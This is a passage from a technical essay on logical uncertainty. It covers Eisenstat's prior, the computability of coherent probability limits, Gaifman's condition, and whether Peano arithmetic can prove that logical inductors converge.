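If two lists contain the same announcements in different orders, they eventually rule out the same assignments to Φ, although one list may take much longer. After that, the comparison of draws applies to the two lists as it did to two days on one list. The limits of their probabilities for ψ differ by at most ε/2 for every ε, so the limits are equal.

The same reasoning identifies the limit, although Demski's post doesn't state this. P∞(ψ) is the chance of keeping ψ when every draw has to be propositionally consistent with all the announcements together. Suppose the announcements are exactly the theorems of PA. Then a set of sentences is propositionally consistent with them exactly when it is consistent with PA, because if finitely many of the sentences contradict PA, the negation of their conjunction is itself a theorem of PA. So the limit is what Demski's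 2012 procedure, which uses an uncomputable consistency check, gives when it starts from the axioms of PA.

The limit is therefore coherent with PA. A theorem has probability 1 from the day it arrives, and a refutable sentence has probability 0 from the day its negation arrives. The other laws of probability hold every day because of the truth tables, and they still hold in the limit. PA's theorems never decide an independent sentence φ, so P∞(φ) lies between μ(φ) and 1 − μ(¬φ) and is therefore neither 0 nor 1.

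### Most sentences have little protection

A reader of Demski's illustrated account of the prior objected that the bounds protect very few sentences. Since the probabilities under μ add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have μ(φ) ≥ 0.01. For any margin ε, only finitely many sentences have bounds that keep them between ε and 1 − ε. (This counts propositionally equivalent sentences, such as φ and φ ∧ φ, as one, since they always have the same probability.) The reader found this especially unnatural in arithmetic, where infinitely many sentences can seem essentially the same, such as those an induction argument yields. Any μ has to single out a few of them for protection.

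The objection is right, and the simplified example shows how large the swings can be. Let μ(φ) be one in a million and μ(¬φ) two in a million, so that the probability of φ is again one third at first. Let each yᵢ and each ¬yᵢ have probability 0.007. After the ten implications, further draws will almost certainly settle all ten of the yᵢ before either φ or ¬φ is drawn. Each yᵢ has an even chance of being true, and φ can be true only if all of them are. The probability of φ therefore falls to about one third of 1/1,024, or 0.0003.

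Convergence guarantees that, for any given order of proofs, a sentence's probability makes only finitely many swings of any fixed size. But it gives no useful bound on how many swings there are or how long they last, and these matter more than the limiting probability to someone who wants to rely on the process's conjectures before the proofs arrive.

The prior also has trouble with statistical evidence. Hahn reports an example by Paul Christiano, originally aimed at Demski's prior. Take 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated atomic sentences, and suppose we learn that exactly 90% of them are true. Each should then have probability of about 0.9. But the drawing procedure is equally likely to keep an atomic sentence or its negation, so it makes about half of them false until it has used up the permitted 10%. All the remaining sentences must then be true. Short sentences tend to be drawn early, so they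 get probabilities near 0.5 instead of 0.9. Eisenstat's prior has the same fault if the announcement spells out the 90% claim using Boolean connectives, since the process responds to an announcement by just resuming the draws.

### Filtered evidence

Eisenstat's prior takes into account how the speaker chooses what to announce, but it assumes one fixed method, random draws from μ, and keeps that assumption however badly it fits. In the ball pit, this would be like still believing that the balls are picked at random after seeing a thousand red ones in a row. A prior that learned the speaker's method may seem better.

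Demski examined the alternative in 2020, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*. A listener hears a series of claims from a speaker, who may choose which truths to mention but never says anything false. The listener knows this, so the listener is certain of X given that the speaker has claimed X. The listener also gives positive probability to the speaker listing each set of sentences that a program could list. Demski showed that no listener with computable beliefs can meet both conditions while keeping the probabilities of X and ¬X from adding up to more than 1.

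For a propositionally coherent listener, this follows from the earlier result about joint probabilities. If the listener gives positive probability c to the speaker listing all the theorems of PA, then, because the speaker is honest, the listener must give those theorems joint probability at least c. But a computable, propositionally coherent prior gives them joint probability 0.

The speaker in this argument can be a short program that lists the theorems of PA, and the listener can work out the speaker's next announcement in advance. But the listener can't compute everything that follows from supposing that the speaker will go on like this forever.

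Eisenstat's prior avoids the contradiction by not being open-minded. It gives probability 1 to the announcements eventually deciding every sentence, and therefore probability 0 to a speaker who announces only theorems of PA, which is the speaker one would want to use it for. The convergence proof still holds, because it applies to each list of announcements separately and doesn't depend on the probability of the whole list.

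*The Impossibility of Rationally Analyzing Partisan News* (2023) proposes a practical case in which Bayes's rule fails, which Demski's post lacked. Two camps of news sources each try to persuade the reader, and each includes some reliable sources that report accurately but selectively on the same reality. The reader doesn't know how common reliable sources are in either camp. Being persuaded by one camp makes most of its sources look believable and most of the other camp's look unreliable. The reader has to judge whether sources are honest as well as how they select what to report, whereas Demski's listener could take honesty for granted.

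### Learning new rules of consistency

A few days after Demski's post, Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to make Eisenstat's prior learn better. Appel modeled the change on an earlier variant of Demski's prior, described in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, that draws programs instead of single sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, which the theory accepts or rejects as a whole, so this variant can give positive probability to all of PA's induction axioms at once.

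Appel saw that this feature doesn't carry over directly. A program can compute Eisenstat's prior because we can say in advance how many draws will almost certainly produce either φ or ¬φ. If a draw can be a program that prints an endless list, φ might appear on the list after any amount of time, so there is no such guarantee.

Appel's solution was to draw programs that check lists instead of printing them. Each program reads a finite list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a set time. Such a program can enforce propositional consistency. It can also enforce trust in another program by rejecting any list that contains both "that program printed φ" and ¬φ.

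The procedure maintains a growing pool of checkers that have accepted every sentence on the list so far. At each step it draws a sentence φ and has every checker test the list with φ added and with ¬φ added. It discards any checker that runs out of time or rejects both versions. If the remaining checkers disagree, it chooses between φ and ¬φ at random, in proportion to the total probability of the checkers on each side, and discards the checkers on the losing side. When the list consists of theorems, a checker that enforces a true rule is never on the losing side, and other checkers are discarded whenever they are wrong. The true rules should therefore come to dominate.

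Appel called the arguments for these properties "handwaving", and an update to the post describes a problem with one of them. Appel had hoped to replace full propositional consistency with a weaker rule that is faster to check. But the weaker rule can accept a list to which neither φ nor ¬φ can be added. The procedure then discards the rule, so a process using this prior would be almost certain that a rule that had always held would eventually fail. Appel suggested allowing the drawing to stop in such cases and rescaling the probabilities of φ and ¬φ so they add up to 1. A later note in the post claims that a program can still approximate the result, but defers the proof.

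Appel also pointed out that the prior conflicts with predicting what will be proved. The prior can be computed only because φ or ¬φ is almost certain to appear within a known number of draws. But a sensible forecast about a hard conjecture may be that neither a proof nor a refutation will be found for an astronomically long time, and Appel found no way to fit such a forecast into the framework.

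## Can the limit be computed?

Logical inductors and Eisenstat's prior both converge to probabilities that are coherent with PA. A program can compute their probabilities for any given day, at least to a close approximation, but no program can compute the limit.

If PA is consistent, no program can print a fraction within 1/3 of P∞(φ) for every sentence φ. Since P∞ is coherent with PA, it gives theorems probability 1 and refutable sentences probability 0, so the program's fraction would be at least 2/3 for every theorem and at most 1/3 for every refutable sentence. Comparing the fraction with 1/2 would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do if PA is consistent. The argument does not depend on how the process reached its limit, so it applies to every assignment of probabilities that is coherent with PA.

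Uncomputability comes in degrees, and a coherent limit can be only one step beyond what a program can compute. But if the probabilities must also allow no numbers other than 0, 1, 2 and so on, no formula of arithmetic can define those probabilities.

### Putnam's two demands

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove both facts in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. Their work is part of inductive logic, an older project that tries to analyse how evidence supports hypotheses by assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. The philosopher Hilary Putnam demanded that the language be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and that the probabilities be accessible. Ideally a machine could compute them, because Putnam thought of an inductive logic as the design for a learning machine.

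These demands conflict once the language includes arithmetic, because obeying the laws of probability then requires logical omniscience. If the language describes only coin tosses and coloured balls, a program can check which sentences follow from which, but science also needs mathematics.

Mercier and colleagues therefore ask how accessible the probabilities can be, using a scale from logic:

- P is computable if a program can print P(φ) to any accuracy on request.
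- P is Σ1 if a program can print better and better lower bounds that approach P(φ), and Π1 if it can do the same with upper bounds.
- P is Δ2, or limit computable, if a program can print a series of guesses that converges to P(φ), perhaps without any sign of how close the latest guess is.
- P is arithmetically definable if some formula of arithmetic, with any number of quantifiers, expresses "the probability of φ is greater than q".

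### Gaifman's condition turns probability into truth

If 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the numbers there are, an existential sentence is true only if one of its instances is. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed a matching rule for probabilities:

P(∃x ψ(x)) = the supremum over n of P(ψ(0) ∨ ψ(1) ∨ … ∨ ψ(n))

The supremum is the smallest number that none of these probabilities exceeds. The rule also means that someone who is certain of every instance of a general statement must be certain of the statement itself.

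If P obeys the laws of probability, assigns probability 1 to every theorem of PA and satisfies Gaifman's condition, then it assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

The proof starts with sentences that a program can check, such as 2+2=4. PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so P is right about all of them, giving probability 1 to the true ones and 0 to the false ones. Now suppose P is right about every instance of ∃xψ(x). If some instance is true, every disjunction of instances long enough to include it has probability 1, and so does ∃xψ(x). If every instance is false, every finite disjunction of instances has probability 0, and so does ∃xψ(x). A universal sentence is the negation of an existential one, so P is right about those too. Every sentence is equivalent to one built from checkable conditions by adding quantifiers one at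 a time, so P is right about every sentence.

The published proof needs two small repairs. The printed theorem has a product where the addition rule requires a sum. The proof also starts one level too high, with sentences of the form "some number passes a test that a program can carry out." Its justification is that PA proves every true sentence of this kind, but PA doesn't refute every false one. For example, PA doesn't refute ¬Con(PA), and only Gaifman's condition forces that sentence's probability to 0.

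Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth now shows that no formula of arithmetic can define P. Suppose a formula True(x) held of exactly the codes of true sentences. The diagonal lemma would give a sentence D with

PA ⊢ D ↔ ¬True(⌜D⌝)

Everything PA proves is true, so D would be true if and only if it was not true. Hence there is no such formula. If P were definable, "the probability of φ is greater than 1/2" would be such a formula, so P is not definable.

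Gaifman and Marc Snir knew of this problem in 1982. They added empirical predicates to the language of arithmetic and required the probabilities to be definable only for Boolean combinations of simple empirical statements, such as "the fiftieth swan is white". Those values determine all the others, given Gaifman's condition. Mercier and colleagues object that the definable probabilities then don't cover arithmetic, which was the reason for enriching the language.

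They also claim that Gaifman's condition follows from the other laws if every model has the same countable domain, with a name for each member. This is wrong, as a counterexample derived here, not taken from a published source, shows. Take a language with one predicate, "black", and a name for each swan in an infinite sequence. Let Mₙ be the model in which only swan n is black. Give a sentence probability 1 if it is true in Mₙ for all large enough n, and 0 otherwise. A sentence names only finitely many swans, so its truth value is the same in every model where the black swan comes after all of them. These probabilities therefore obey the addition rule and give 1 to every sentence that is true in every model. But "some swan is black" has probability 1, while "one of the first n swans is black" has probability 0 for every n, which violates Gaifman's condition.

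The published proof assumes that the probabilities are countably additive, which in this setting already requires Gaifman's condition. The collapse into truth doesn't depend on the mistaken claim. The mistake also doesn't make the collapse avoidable, because a rule that gives probability 1 to everything true of the standard numbers gives 1 to every arithmetical truth.

### A coherent assignment that is limit computable

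Mercier and colleagues next make the problem easier by dropping Gaifman's condition and asking only that the probabilities respect what PA proves, as coherence requires. They use a method named after Adolf Lindenbaum. Solomon Feferman showed in 1960 how to carry it out within PA.

A completion of PA is a consistent theory that contains PA and, for every sentence of arithmetic, either the sentence or its negation. To build one, we list the sentences as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Starting with PA, we add each sentence in turn if it is consistent with everything so far, and otherwise add its negation. We then give probability 1 to the sentences in the completion and 0 to the rest. These probabilities are coherent because the completion, like a row of a truth table, makes every sentence true or false in a way that respects the logical connectives.

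No program can carry out these consistency checks, but a program can guess their results. On day s, it treats a set of sentences as consistent if no proof of at most s characters derives a contradiction from them. Its decision about φ₁ can change at most once, when it finds a refutation. Its decision about φ₂ can change at most once before φ₁ is rejected and twice from then on, because the program has to reconsider φ₂ when it rejects φ₁. In general, the decision about φₙ changes fewer than 2ⁿ times and then stays fixed, so the completion is limit computable, although we don't know in advance when the last change will happen. (The count is a direct derivation.)

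A single completion is useless as a prior because Bayes's rule can't change probabilities that are all 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues avoid this by taking a weighted average of several completions, each built from PA plus different empirical statements. The same method works in pure arithmetic. An equally weighted average of one completion of PA + Con(PA) and one of PA + ¬Con(PA) gives Con(PA) probability 1/2. The average is still limit computable, and conditioning on Con(PA) moves all the probability to the first completion.

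### Why nothing more accessible will do

No coherent assignment is Σ1 or Π1. Suppose a program could print lower bounds that approach P(φ) for every sentence φ. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ), its lower bounds for ¬φ would give upper bounds that approach P(φ). The program could then compute P(φ) to any accuracy by waiting until the two bounds were close enough. The same argument works if the program prints upper bounds. So a coherent assignment that is Σ1 or Π1 would be computable, but no coherent assignment is computable.

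Mercier and colleagues prove this by another route, known as a leftmost-path argument, which shows how to extract a completion of PA from any coherent P. Go through φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, choosing each sentence or its negation so that the conjunction C of all the choices keeps a positive probability. This is always possible, because

P(C ∧ φ) + P(C ∧ ¬φ) = P(C) > 0

and so at least one of the two terms is positive. A conjunction that PA refutes has probability 0, so PA refutes none of these conjunctions, and the choices form a completion of PA.

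If P were computable, a program could make the choices by approximating both terms more and more closely until one was clearly positive. The published version has the program take the leftmost branch with positive probability. That doesn't work as stated, because a program can't confirm by approximation that a probability is exactly 0, so it could wait forever before moving right. It has to take whichever branch it first finds to have positive probability.

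The result would be a computable completion of PA, which cannot exist because it would computably separate the theorems of PA from the sentences PA refutes. Mercier and colleagues appeal to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, but they need Rosser's form of it, since a completion may contain false sentences such as ¬Con(PA).

The argument also shows how hard it is to compute a coherent assignment. Anyone with access to a coherent assignment can compute a completion of PA, and every completion is itself a coherent assignment.

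The limits of logical inductors and Eisenstat's prior are therefore as accessible as this scale allows. A logical inductor prints an exact fraction for P_n(φ) on day n. For Eisenstat's prior, a program that lists the theorems of PA can print a fraction within 1/n of P_n(φ), and these fractions have the same limit as P_n(φ). *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* notes that the limit of Demski's 2012 prior is equally accessible. Unlike a single completion, all three assign independent sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

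### Why there is no computable rate of convergence

A convergent process would be easier to use if we knew how long to run it. But no program N can compute, for every sentence φ, a day N(φ) after which the probability of φ always stays less than 1/2 away from its limit, even though this would be a very weak guarantee.

The diagonal lemma produces a sentence on which N fails. Write d for the day N(D) + 1, and let D satisfy

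PA ⊢ D ↔ P_d(D) < 1/2

D is the earlier sentence about its own probability on day 100, with d in place of 100. If the process gives D a probability below 1/2 on day d, the limit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Either way, the probability on day d is at least 1/2 away from the limit, although N was supposed to guarantee that it would be closer.

There are finitely many sentences of each length, so for each length there is a day after which all their probabilities stay within, say, 1/3 of their limits. No computable function of the length can bound that day, because we could use such a function as N.

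The argument applies to any program whose printed probabilities converge to a coherent limit, so switching to another such program doesn't make the limit computable. A better algorithm's probabilities may settle sooner for the sentences people care about, but no program can compute, for every sentence, when its probability has settled.

### What the limit gets wrong

Some true sentences must have limiting probabilities that are too low. The simplest examples have two alternating quantifiers. A Σ2 sentence has the form "there is a number x such that for every number y, x and y pass the test", where the test is one a program can carry out. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every number x there is a number y such that x and y pass the test". The twin prime conjecture is Π2 because it is the claim that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2.

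Use the diagonal lemma to obtain a sentence D for which PA proves

D ↔ ∃N ∀n (n > N → P_n(D) < 1/2)

The right-hand side says that the probability of D eventually stays below 1/2. If D is true, its limiting probability is at most 1/2. If D is false, its probability is 1/2 or more on infinitely many days, so the limit is at least 1/2. Then ¬D is a true sentence whose limiting probability is at most 1/2. So every coherent, limit-computable assignment gives at most 1/2 to some true Σ2 or Π2 sentence. (This is a direct derivation.)

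Will Sawin and Demski found a more serious version of this problem at a research workshop in July 2013. Their results appear in *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They considered a reasoner that becomes certain of a true Π1 sentence, which says that every number passes a test, as it sees more examples. This is Gaifman's condition restricted to the simplest general statements, and it seems reasonable. Sawin and Demski proved that if the reasoner also has some plausible coherence properties, its limiting probabilities for some short true Π2 sentences must be arbitrarily low.

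A small change to the previous argument shows how this happens, though their proof may differ. Suppose the reasoner gives limiting probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence, and never gives an existential sentence a lower probability than one of its instances. Then it gives limiting probability 1 to every true Σ2 sentence, because each has a true Π1 instance. Now replace 1/2 with 0.999 in the definition of D. If D were true, its limit would be both 1 and at most 0.999. So D is false, its limit is at least 0.999, and the true Π2 sentence ¬D has a limiting probability of at most 0.001. The same argument works for any other margin.

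The conflict is sharper for a fully coherent process. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no process can be computably approximable, coherent in the limit and certain of every true Π1 sentence. Logical inductors give up the third property, remaining permanently unsure of some true general statements however many examples they see. This keeps them from being forced to become nearly certain that a true Π2 sentence is false.

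### Is a limit-computable probability of any use?

Mercier and colleagues conclude that limit-computable probabilities fail Putnam's second demand. At any finite stage, we don't know how close the current guess is to the limit, or whether it is too high or too low. With a lower bound, we could at least say, for example, that the probability is at least 0.4. They regard a limit-computable probability as no more useful to finite beings than one that arithmetic can't define.

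They anticipate the reply that statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit. They answer that large-sample theory often gives the rate at which an estimate improves, and that sensible scientists trust it on finite data only when that rate is reasonable. Conditioning on evidence doesn't help, because a conditional probability is a ratio of two limit-computable numbers and is therefore also limit computable, with the same lack of guarantees. The absence of a computable rate supports their case, because it means that no further analysis can supply the missing guarantee for all sentences.

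But this objection treats P_n(φ) only as an estimate of P∞(φ). The theorems about logical inductors, which Mercier and colleagues don't discuss, also concern the probabilities before the limit. Suppose one sentence says a certain program outputs 0 on input 7, and another says it outputs 1. A process could give both sentences probability 1 until the program finished and still be coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues want a reasoner to notice that the sentences exclude each other and keep their total probability to at most about 1 before anyone can finish the computation. They prove that logical inductors learn to do this for sequences of such sentences that a program can generate quickly. Logical inductors also learn to give about 10% probability to claims that a distant digit of π is a 7, if there is no efficient way to predict the digits.

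These guarantees concern a new sentence each day, such as a claim about the nth digit on day n, so they don't depend on how close any one sentence's probability is to its limit. That closeness is a doubtful measure of usefulness anyway, since the limiting probabilities of some true sentences are wrong.

Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that learns logic without knowing every theorem in advance. They suggest requiring only that someone who has learned A and A → B be certain of B. The daily probabilities of a logical inductor are a candidate for something like this, since a program computes them and they become more coherent over time.

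Still, the guarantees about probabilities before the limit are also asymptotic. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if you change its probabilities on finitely many days. So a process could give every sentence probability 1/2 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days, follow a logical inductor after that, and satisfy all the same theorems. Being a logical inductor therefore guarantees nothing about the probabilities on any particular day. To rely on them, we would need to know how quickly a specific algorithm learns, and Garrabrant and colleagues say theirs is impractical and has poor convergence bounds.

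## Can Peano arithmetic prove that these processes converge?

PA can prove that a logical inductor converges, provided the program includes a suitable instruction for what to do if PA turns out to be inconsistent. The same is true of a process that uses Eisenstat's prior. But PA can't prove that either process converges to probabilities that are coherent with PA, because this would amount to proving its own consistency.

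This is because the convergence proofs assume that PA is consistent. For logical inductors, the assumption is implicit in the definition of a successful betting strategy.

### Why the prices of a logical inductor converge

A logical inductor treats P_n(φ) as the price on day n of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. A trader is a program that outputs a rule each day for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It must produce the rule for day n in time polynomial in n. The rule can depend on prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't switch the trader abruptly from buying to selling.

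Many sentences are never proved or refuted, so shares in them may never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds to value such shares. A world makes every sentence true or false in a way that respects the Boolean connectives, and it is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true. A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus what its shares would be worth if that world were the real one. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

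Suppose the price of φ doesn't converge. Then it must keep swinging across some fixed gap. Say it is below 0.30 on infinitely many days and above 0.70 on infinitely many others. Consider a trader that always holds between zero and one share of φ. When the price is below 0.40, the trader buys a fraction of the amount it needs to reach one share. This fraction rises from zero at a price of 0.40 to one at 0.30. When the price is above 0.60, the trader sells a fraction of its holding, rising from zero at 0.60 to one at 0.70.

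The trader always buys at least 0.10 below a price of 0.50 and sells at least 0.10 above it. Its cash is therefore at least

0.10 × (total shares traded so far) − 0.50 × (shares now held)

The trader never holds more than one share, so its cash never falls below −0.50. Because the price keeps swinging, its holding goes from zero to one share and back infinitely often, and its cash grows without limit. Any share it still holds is worth at least 0 in every world. The trader therefore exploits the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor.

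The limit of one share is essential. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a trader without one might buy 10 shares before selling them, then 100, then 1,000. It would profit each time it sold, but its possible losses would be unbounded, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market.

### Where the proof assumes consistency

The proof assumes that plausible worlds still exist on arbitrarily late days. If PA were inconsistent, D_n would eventually contain both a sentence and its negation. No world makes both true, so from then on there would be no plausible worlds, and nothing the trader earned would count towards exploitation. Its profit before that day would be limited. So no trader could exploit any market, and every market would be a logical inductor, even one in which every price alternated between 0 and 1 forever.

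Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the theory is consistent. As Garrabrant notes in the post on trusting limits, PA can follow their proof if it makes the same assumption. For the algorithm in their paper, this gives

PA ⊢ Con(PA) → ∀φ Conv(φ)

PA can't always remove the condition, even for a program that it proves to be a logical inductor. The following example is a derivation, not a published result. Suppose the paper's algorithm is modified so that if D_n ever becomes propositionally inconsistent, it sets all probabilities to 0 on even days and 1 on odd days from then on. PA proves that the new program is a logical inductor, because if PA is consistent, the added instruction never runs and the prices are the same as before, and if PA is inconsistent, every market is a logical inductor. But PA also proves that if the probability of any sentence converges, the instruction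 never runs, and so PA is consistent. If PA proved Conv(φ) for some sentence φ, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The probabilities do all converge, because PA is in fact consistent.

### What the published algorithm does when no world is left

Whether PA can prove that the original algorithm converges depends on what that algorithm would do after finding a contradiction, and the paper doesn't settle this.

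The algorithm works from a list of all traders. On day n, it combines the first n into one trader, which includes versions of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, weighted so that the total possible loss is finite. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day in any world, plausible or not. These gains add up to less than $1 over all days, so the combined trader doesn't exploit the market. If any single trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too, so none does.

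The algorithm scales down a trader's trades to keep the trader within its budget. Suppose a trader with a budget of $5 has already lost $3 in some plausible world, and today's trade could lose another $4 there. Only $2 is left, so the algorithm must halve the trade. It calculates a factor like this for every plausible world and multiplies the trade by the smallest.

When no plausible worlds are left, there is no smallest factor, and the definition doesn't give a value. One of the paper's lemmas implies that the factor should be 1. According to the lemma, budgeting doesn't change a trade if the trader has stayed within its budget in every plausible world up to and including today. If there are no plausible worlds today, this condition holds automatically for today. Any trader that was within its budget before the contradiction would then trade without restriction, and the paper doesn't show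 that the resulting prices would converge.

A programmer could also make the factor 0. The combined trader would then stop trading, and every price would be 0 from then on, because the algorithm gives price 0 to any sentence that the combined trader doesn't trade. The programmer would also have to remove a shortcut for adding up the versions with large budgets, because it relies on the lemma. PA could then prove that the prices converge.

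Garrabrant and colleagues didn't need to choose between these. Their theorem that every deductive process has a logical inductor holds even for inconsistent processes, because any market is a logical inductor for an inconsistent process. The choice may affect what PA can prove about the algorithm's prices, though it doesn't change the prices themselves.

### Setting every probability to 0

Garrabrant's instruction to set all probabilities to 0 forever after a contradiction makes the choice explicit. PA can then prove convergence by considering two cases:

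- If PA is consistent, the instruction never runs. The program is then the original algorithm, and the conditional proof shows that its probabilities converge.
- If PA is inconsistent, the instruction runs on some day N. Every probability is 0 from then on, so this N works for every sentence and every tolerance.

PA doesn't have to prove which case holds, so it proves ∀φ Conv(φ) without extra assumptions. This single proof covers every sentence, so the result is an example of the second of the four claims distinguished at the start.

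The same two cases show that PA could also prove convergence if the process froze the probabilities at their last values instead of using 0. A commenter on the post considered this version but gave up on it because it didn't seem to help with trusting the limit.

The method works because any inconsistency in a theory eventually shows up in a finite list of its theorems, so a program can watch for one and respond. This is also true of much stronger theories, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent (assuming that it is), but by the same argument it can prove that a logical inductor over ZFC converges if the inductor includes the instruction for responding to an inconsistency. So a proof that a reasoner's beliefs will converge is no evidence that its axioms are consistent.

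### Switching to another theory

With Garrabrant's instruction, PA can't prove that even a trivially true sentence has limit 1, which is why the process doesn't trust its limits. The same commenter proposed changing the deductive process instead of the prices. If D_n turns out to be propositionally inconsistent, the program discards it and goes back to the previous day's list. It then adds one sentence a day, always choosing the first sentence in some fixed order that is propositionally consistent with the list so far. (The program also has to skip sentences that are already on the list, which the comment doesn't mention. Otherwise it could add the same sentence every day.)

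The replacement theory would be rather arbitrary, because only the Boolean connectives constrain what the program adds. But the list would be propositionally consistent every day, and PA can prove this because the program checks it with a truth table. So a plausible world always exists, and the convergence proof works without assuming Con(PA). Since PA is consistent, the program never makes the switch, and its lists are the same as before.

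PA can also prove that the limit is coherent with the theory made up of all the sentences on the lists. Garrabrant and colleagues' proof of coherence uses traders like the one above. Suppose that φ is on one of the lists, but its limiting price is 0.9. Once the price has settled near that value, a trader can buy one share every day and gain about 10 cents each time, since the share is worth $1 in every plausible world. Similar traders would profit if the price of a refuted sentence stayed above 0, or if the prices of two incompatible sentences didn't add up to the price of their disjunction. These arguments also require that plausible worlds exist, which the commenter's program guarantees.

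Garrabrant's post ends by suggesting a similar idea, adding a theorem to the list only if it is propositionally consistent with those already there. The program would skip any theorem that causes a contradiction and continue, instead of switching to a new rule. Garrabrant observes that PA would then prove that the algorithm is a logical inductor over some consistent propositional theory, even if PA can't decide whether that theory is PA.

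### Why PA can't prove coherence with PA

In fact, the theory is PA, and the limit is coherent with it. But no process can be written so that PA proves this about its limit. The argument is a short direct derivation. Suppose that PA proved both

∀φ (Prov(φ) → P∞(φ) = 1)

and

P∞(0=1) = 0

If PA proved 0=1, the first statement would make P∞(0=1) equal to 1, while the second makes it 0. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it would prove that there is no proof of 0=1. This is Con(PA), which PA can't prove if it is consistent.

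The argument doesn't depend on how the process works, so it applies to both markets and Bayesian updating. It doesn't require certainty either, since PA can't prove that all its theorems have limits above 1/2 if it also proves that 0=1 has a limit below 1/2.

Depending on the instruction, PA can prove either that 0=1 has limit 0 or that every theorem has limit 1. With Garrabrant's instruction, PA proves that P∞(0=1) = 0, because the limit is 0 whether or not PA is consistent. If the instruction set all probabilities to 1 instead, PA would prove that every theorem has limit 1, but it could no longer prove that 0=1 has limit 0.

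For the commenter's program, PA can prove that P∞(t) = 1 for any particular theorem t. It can prove that t appears on the list on a certain day and that the list is still propositionally consistent then, and it follows that t stays on the list forever. If s is refutable, the same argument applied to ¬s lets PA prove that P∞(s) = 0. The general statement is that for every sentence s, if PA proves s, then P∞(s) = 1. This is harder to prove because it also covers sentences that aren't theorems. For 0=1, it implies that if PA proves 0=1, then P∞(0=1) = 1. PA proves that P∞(0=1) = 0, so to prove the general statement, it would have to prove that 0=1 has no proof in PA.

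The stronger theory PA + Con(PA) proves that the limit is coherent with PA, using the published proofs as they stand. But the same problem arises for a process that learns the theorems of PA + Con(PA), because proving that its limit is coherent with them would require PA + Con(PA) to prove its own consistency.

### Eisenstat's prior

The convergence proof for Eisenstat's prior applies to any infinite, propositionally consistent list of announcements. If the list is defined as the theorems of PA in the order a program finds them, then PA can't prove that the list is propositionally consistent, because that statement is equivalent to Con(PA).

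For this version, Peano arithmetic (PA) can't even prove that the probabilities are always defined. The prior gives probability 0 to any announcement that contradicts the earlier ones, so if one arrived, Bayes's rule would require dividing by zero. PA can therefore prove convergence only if it assumes its own consistency.

The filter that Garrabrant suggested for logical inductors solves this problem too. Before announcing a theorem, the program checks with a truth table whether it contradicts the earlier announcements, and skips it if it does. The list is then propositionally consistent by construction. It is also infinite, because theorems of the form φ → φ always pass the check. PA can therefore use the convergence proof without assuming anything about its own consistency. (This application to Eisenstat's prior is a direct derivation, not something the published accounts discuss.)

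Since PA is consistent, the program never skips a theorem, so the two versions assign the same probabilities. But PA can prove convergence only when the program's input is described as "the theorems of PA that pass the filter", not as "the theorems of PA".

The filter also shows that PA can't prove one of the prior's best features, that it never becomes certain about an independent sentence. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so if PA were inconsistent, the program would eventually consider every sentence for announcement. It would announce each one unless its earlier announcements had already refuted it. The announcements would therefore settle every sentence, and every limit would be 0 or 1. PA can prove all this, so if it proved that some sentence had a limit strictly between 0 and 1, it would also prove Con(PA), which it can't. PA therefore can't prove that any sentence has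 such a limit, even though Con(PA) does.

### Fitting the proofs into PA

Garrabrant's post states in a sentence or two what PA proves, but does not check that PA can express each step of the published proofs. Those proofs refer to real numbers, continuous functions and infinite worlds, while PA's variables range only over natural numbers. The following explanation of why the proofs still work is derived directly, using a standard result in logic.

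PA has to refer to the limit by a formula, since no program computes it. For example, P∞(φ) = 1 means

∀k ∃N ∀n (n > N → P_n(φ) > 1 − 1/k)

The definition of a logical inductor takes a little more work to state in arithmetic. It refers to every trader, but each trader is a program with a polynomial time limit, so a number can code it. It also refers to worlds, each of which assigns a truth value to infinitely many sentences. But by day n a trader has traded only finitely many sentences, and D_n is finite, so a truth table for the sentences involved is enough to work out the trader's net worth in every plausible world.

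The proofs use more than arithmetic in one important place. To set prices, the algorithm searches lists of fractions until it finds a list at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed point theorem to show that the search succeeds. The theorem says that any continuous function from a cube of any finite dimension to itself has a fixed point, which is a point that the function maps to itself. They define a function that raises the price of whatever the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the trader buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it can't profit in any world. Fractions close enough to the fixed point keep its profit below 2⁻ⁿ.

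PA has to be able to prove that this search always ends. Otherwise, it couldn't prove that the process has prices every day, let alone that they converge.

A theory called ACA₀ makes this easier to show. It extends PA with variables for sets of natural numbers and with axioms that guarantee a set for every property defined by an arithmetical formula. The formula can contain free variables for sets, but its quantifiers range only over numbers. Sets can code real numbers and continuous functions, so ACA₀ can prove Brouwer's theorem and carry out the rest of the argument in roughly its published form.

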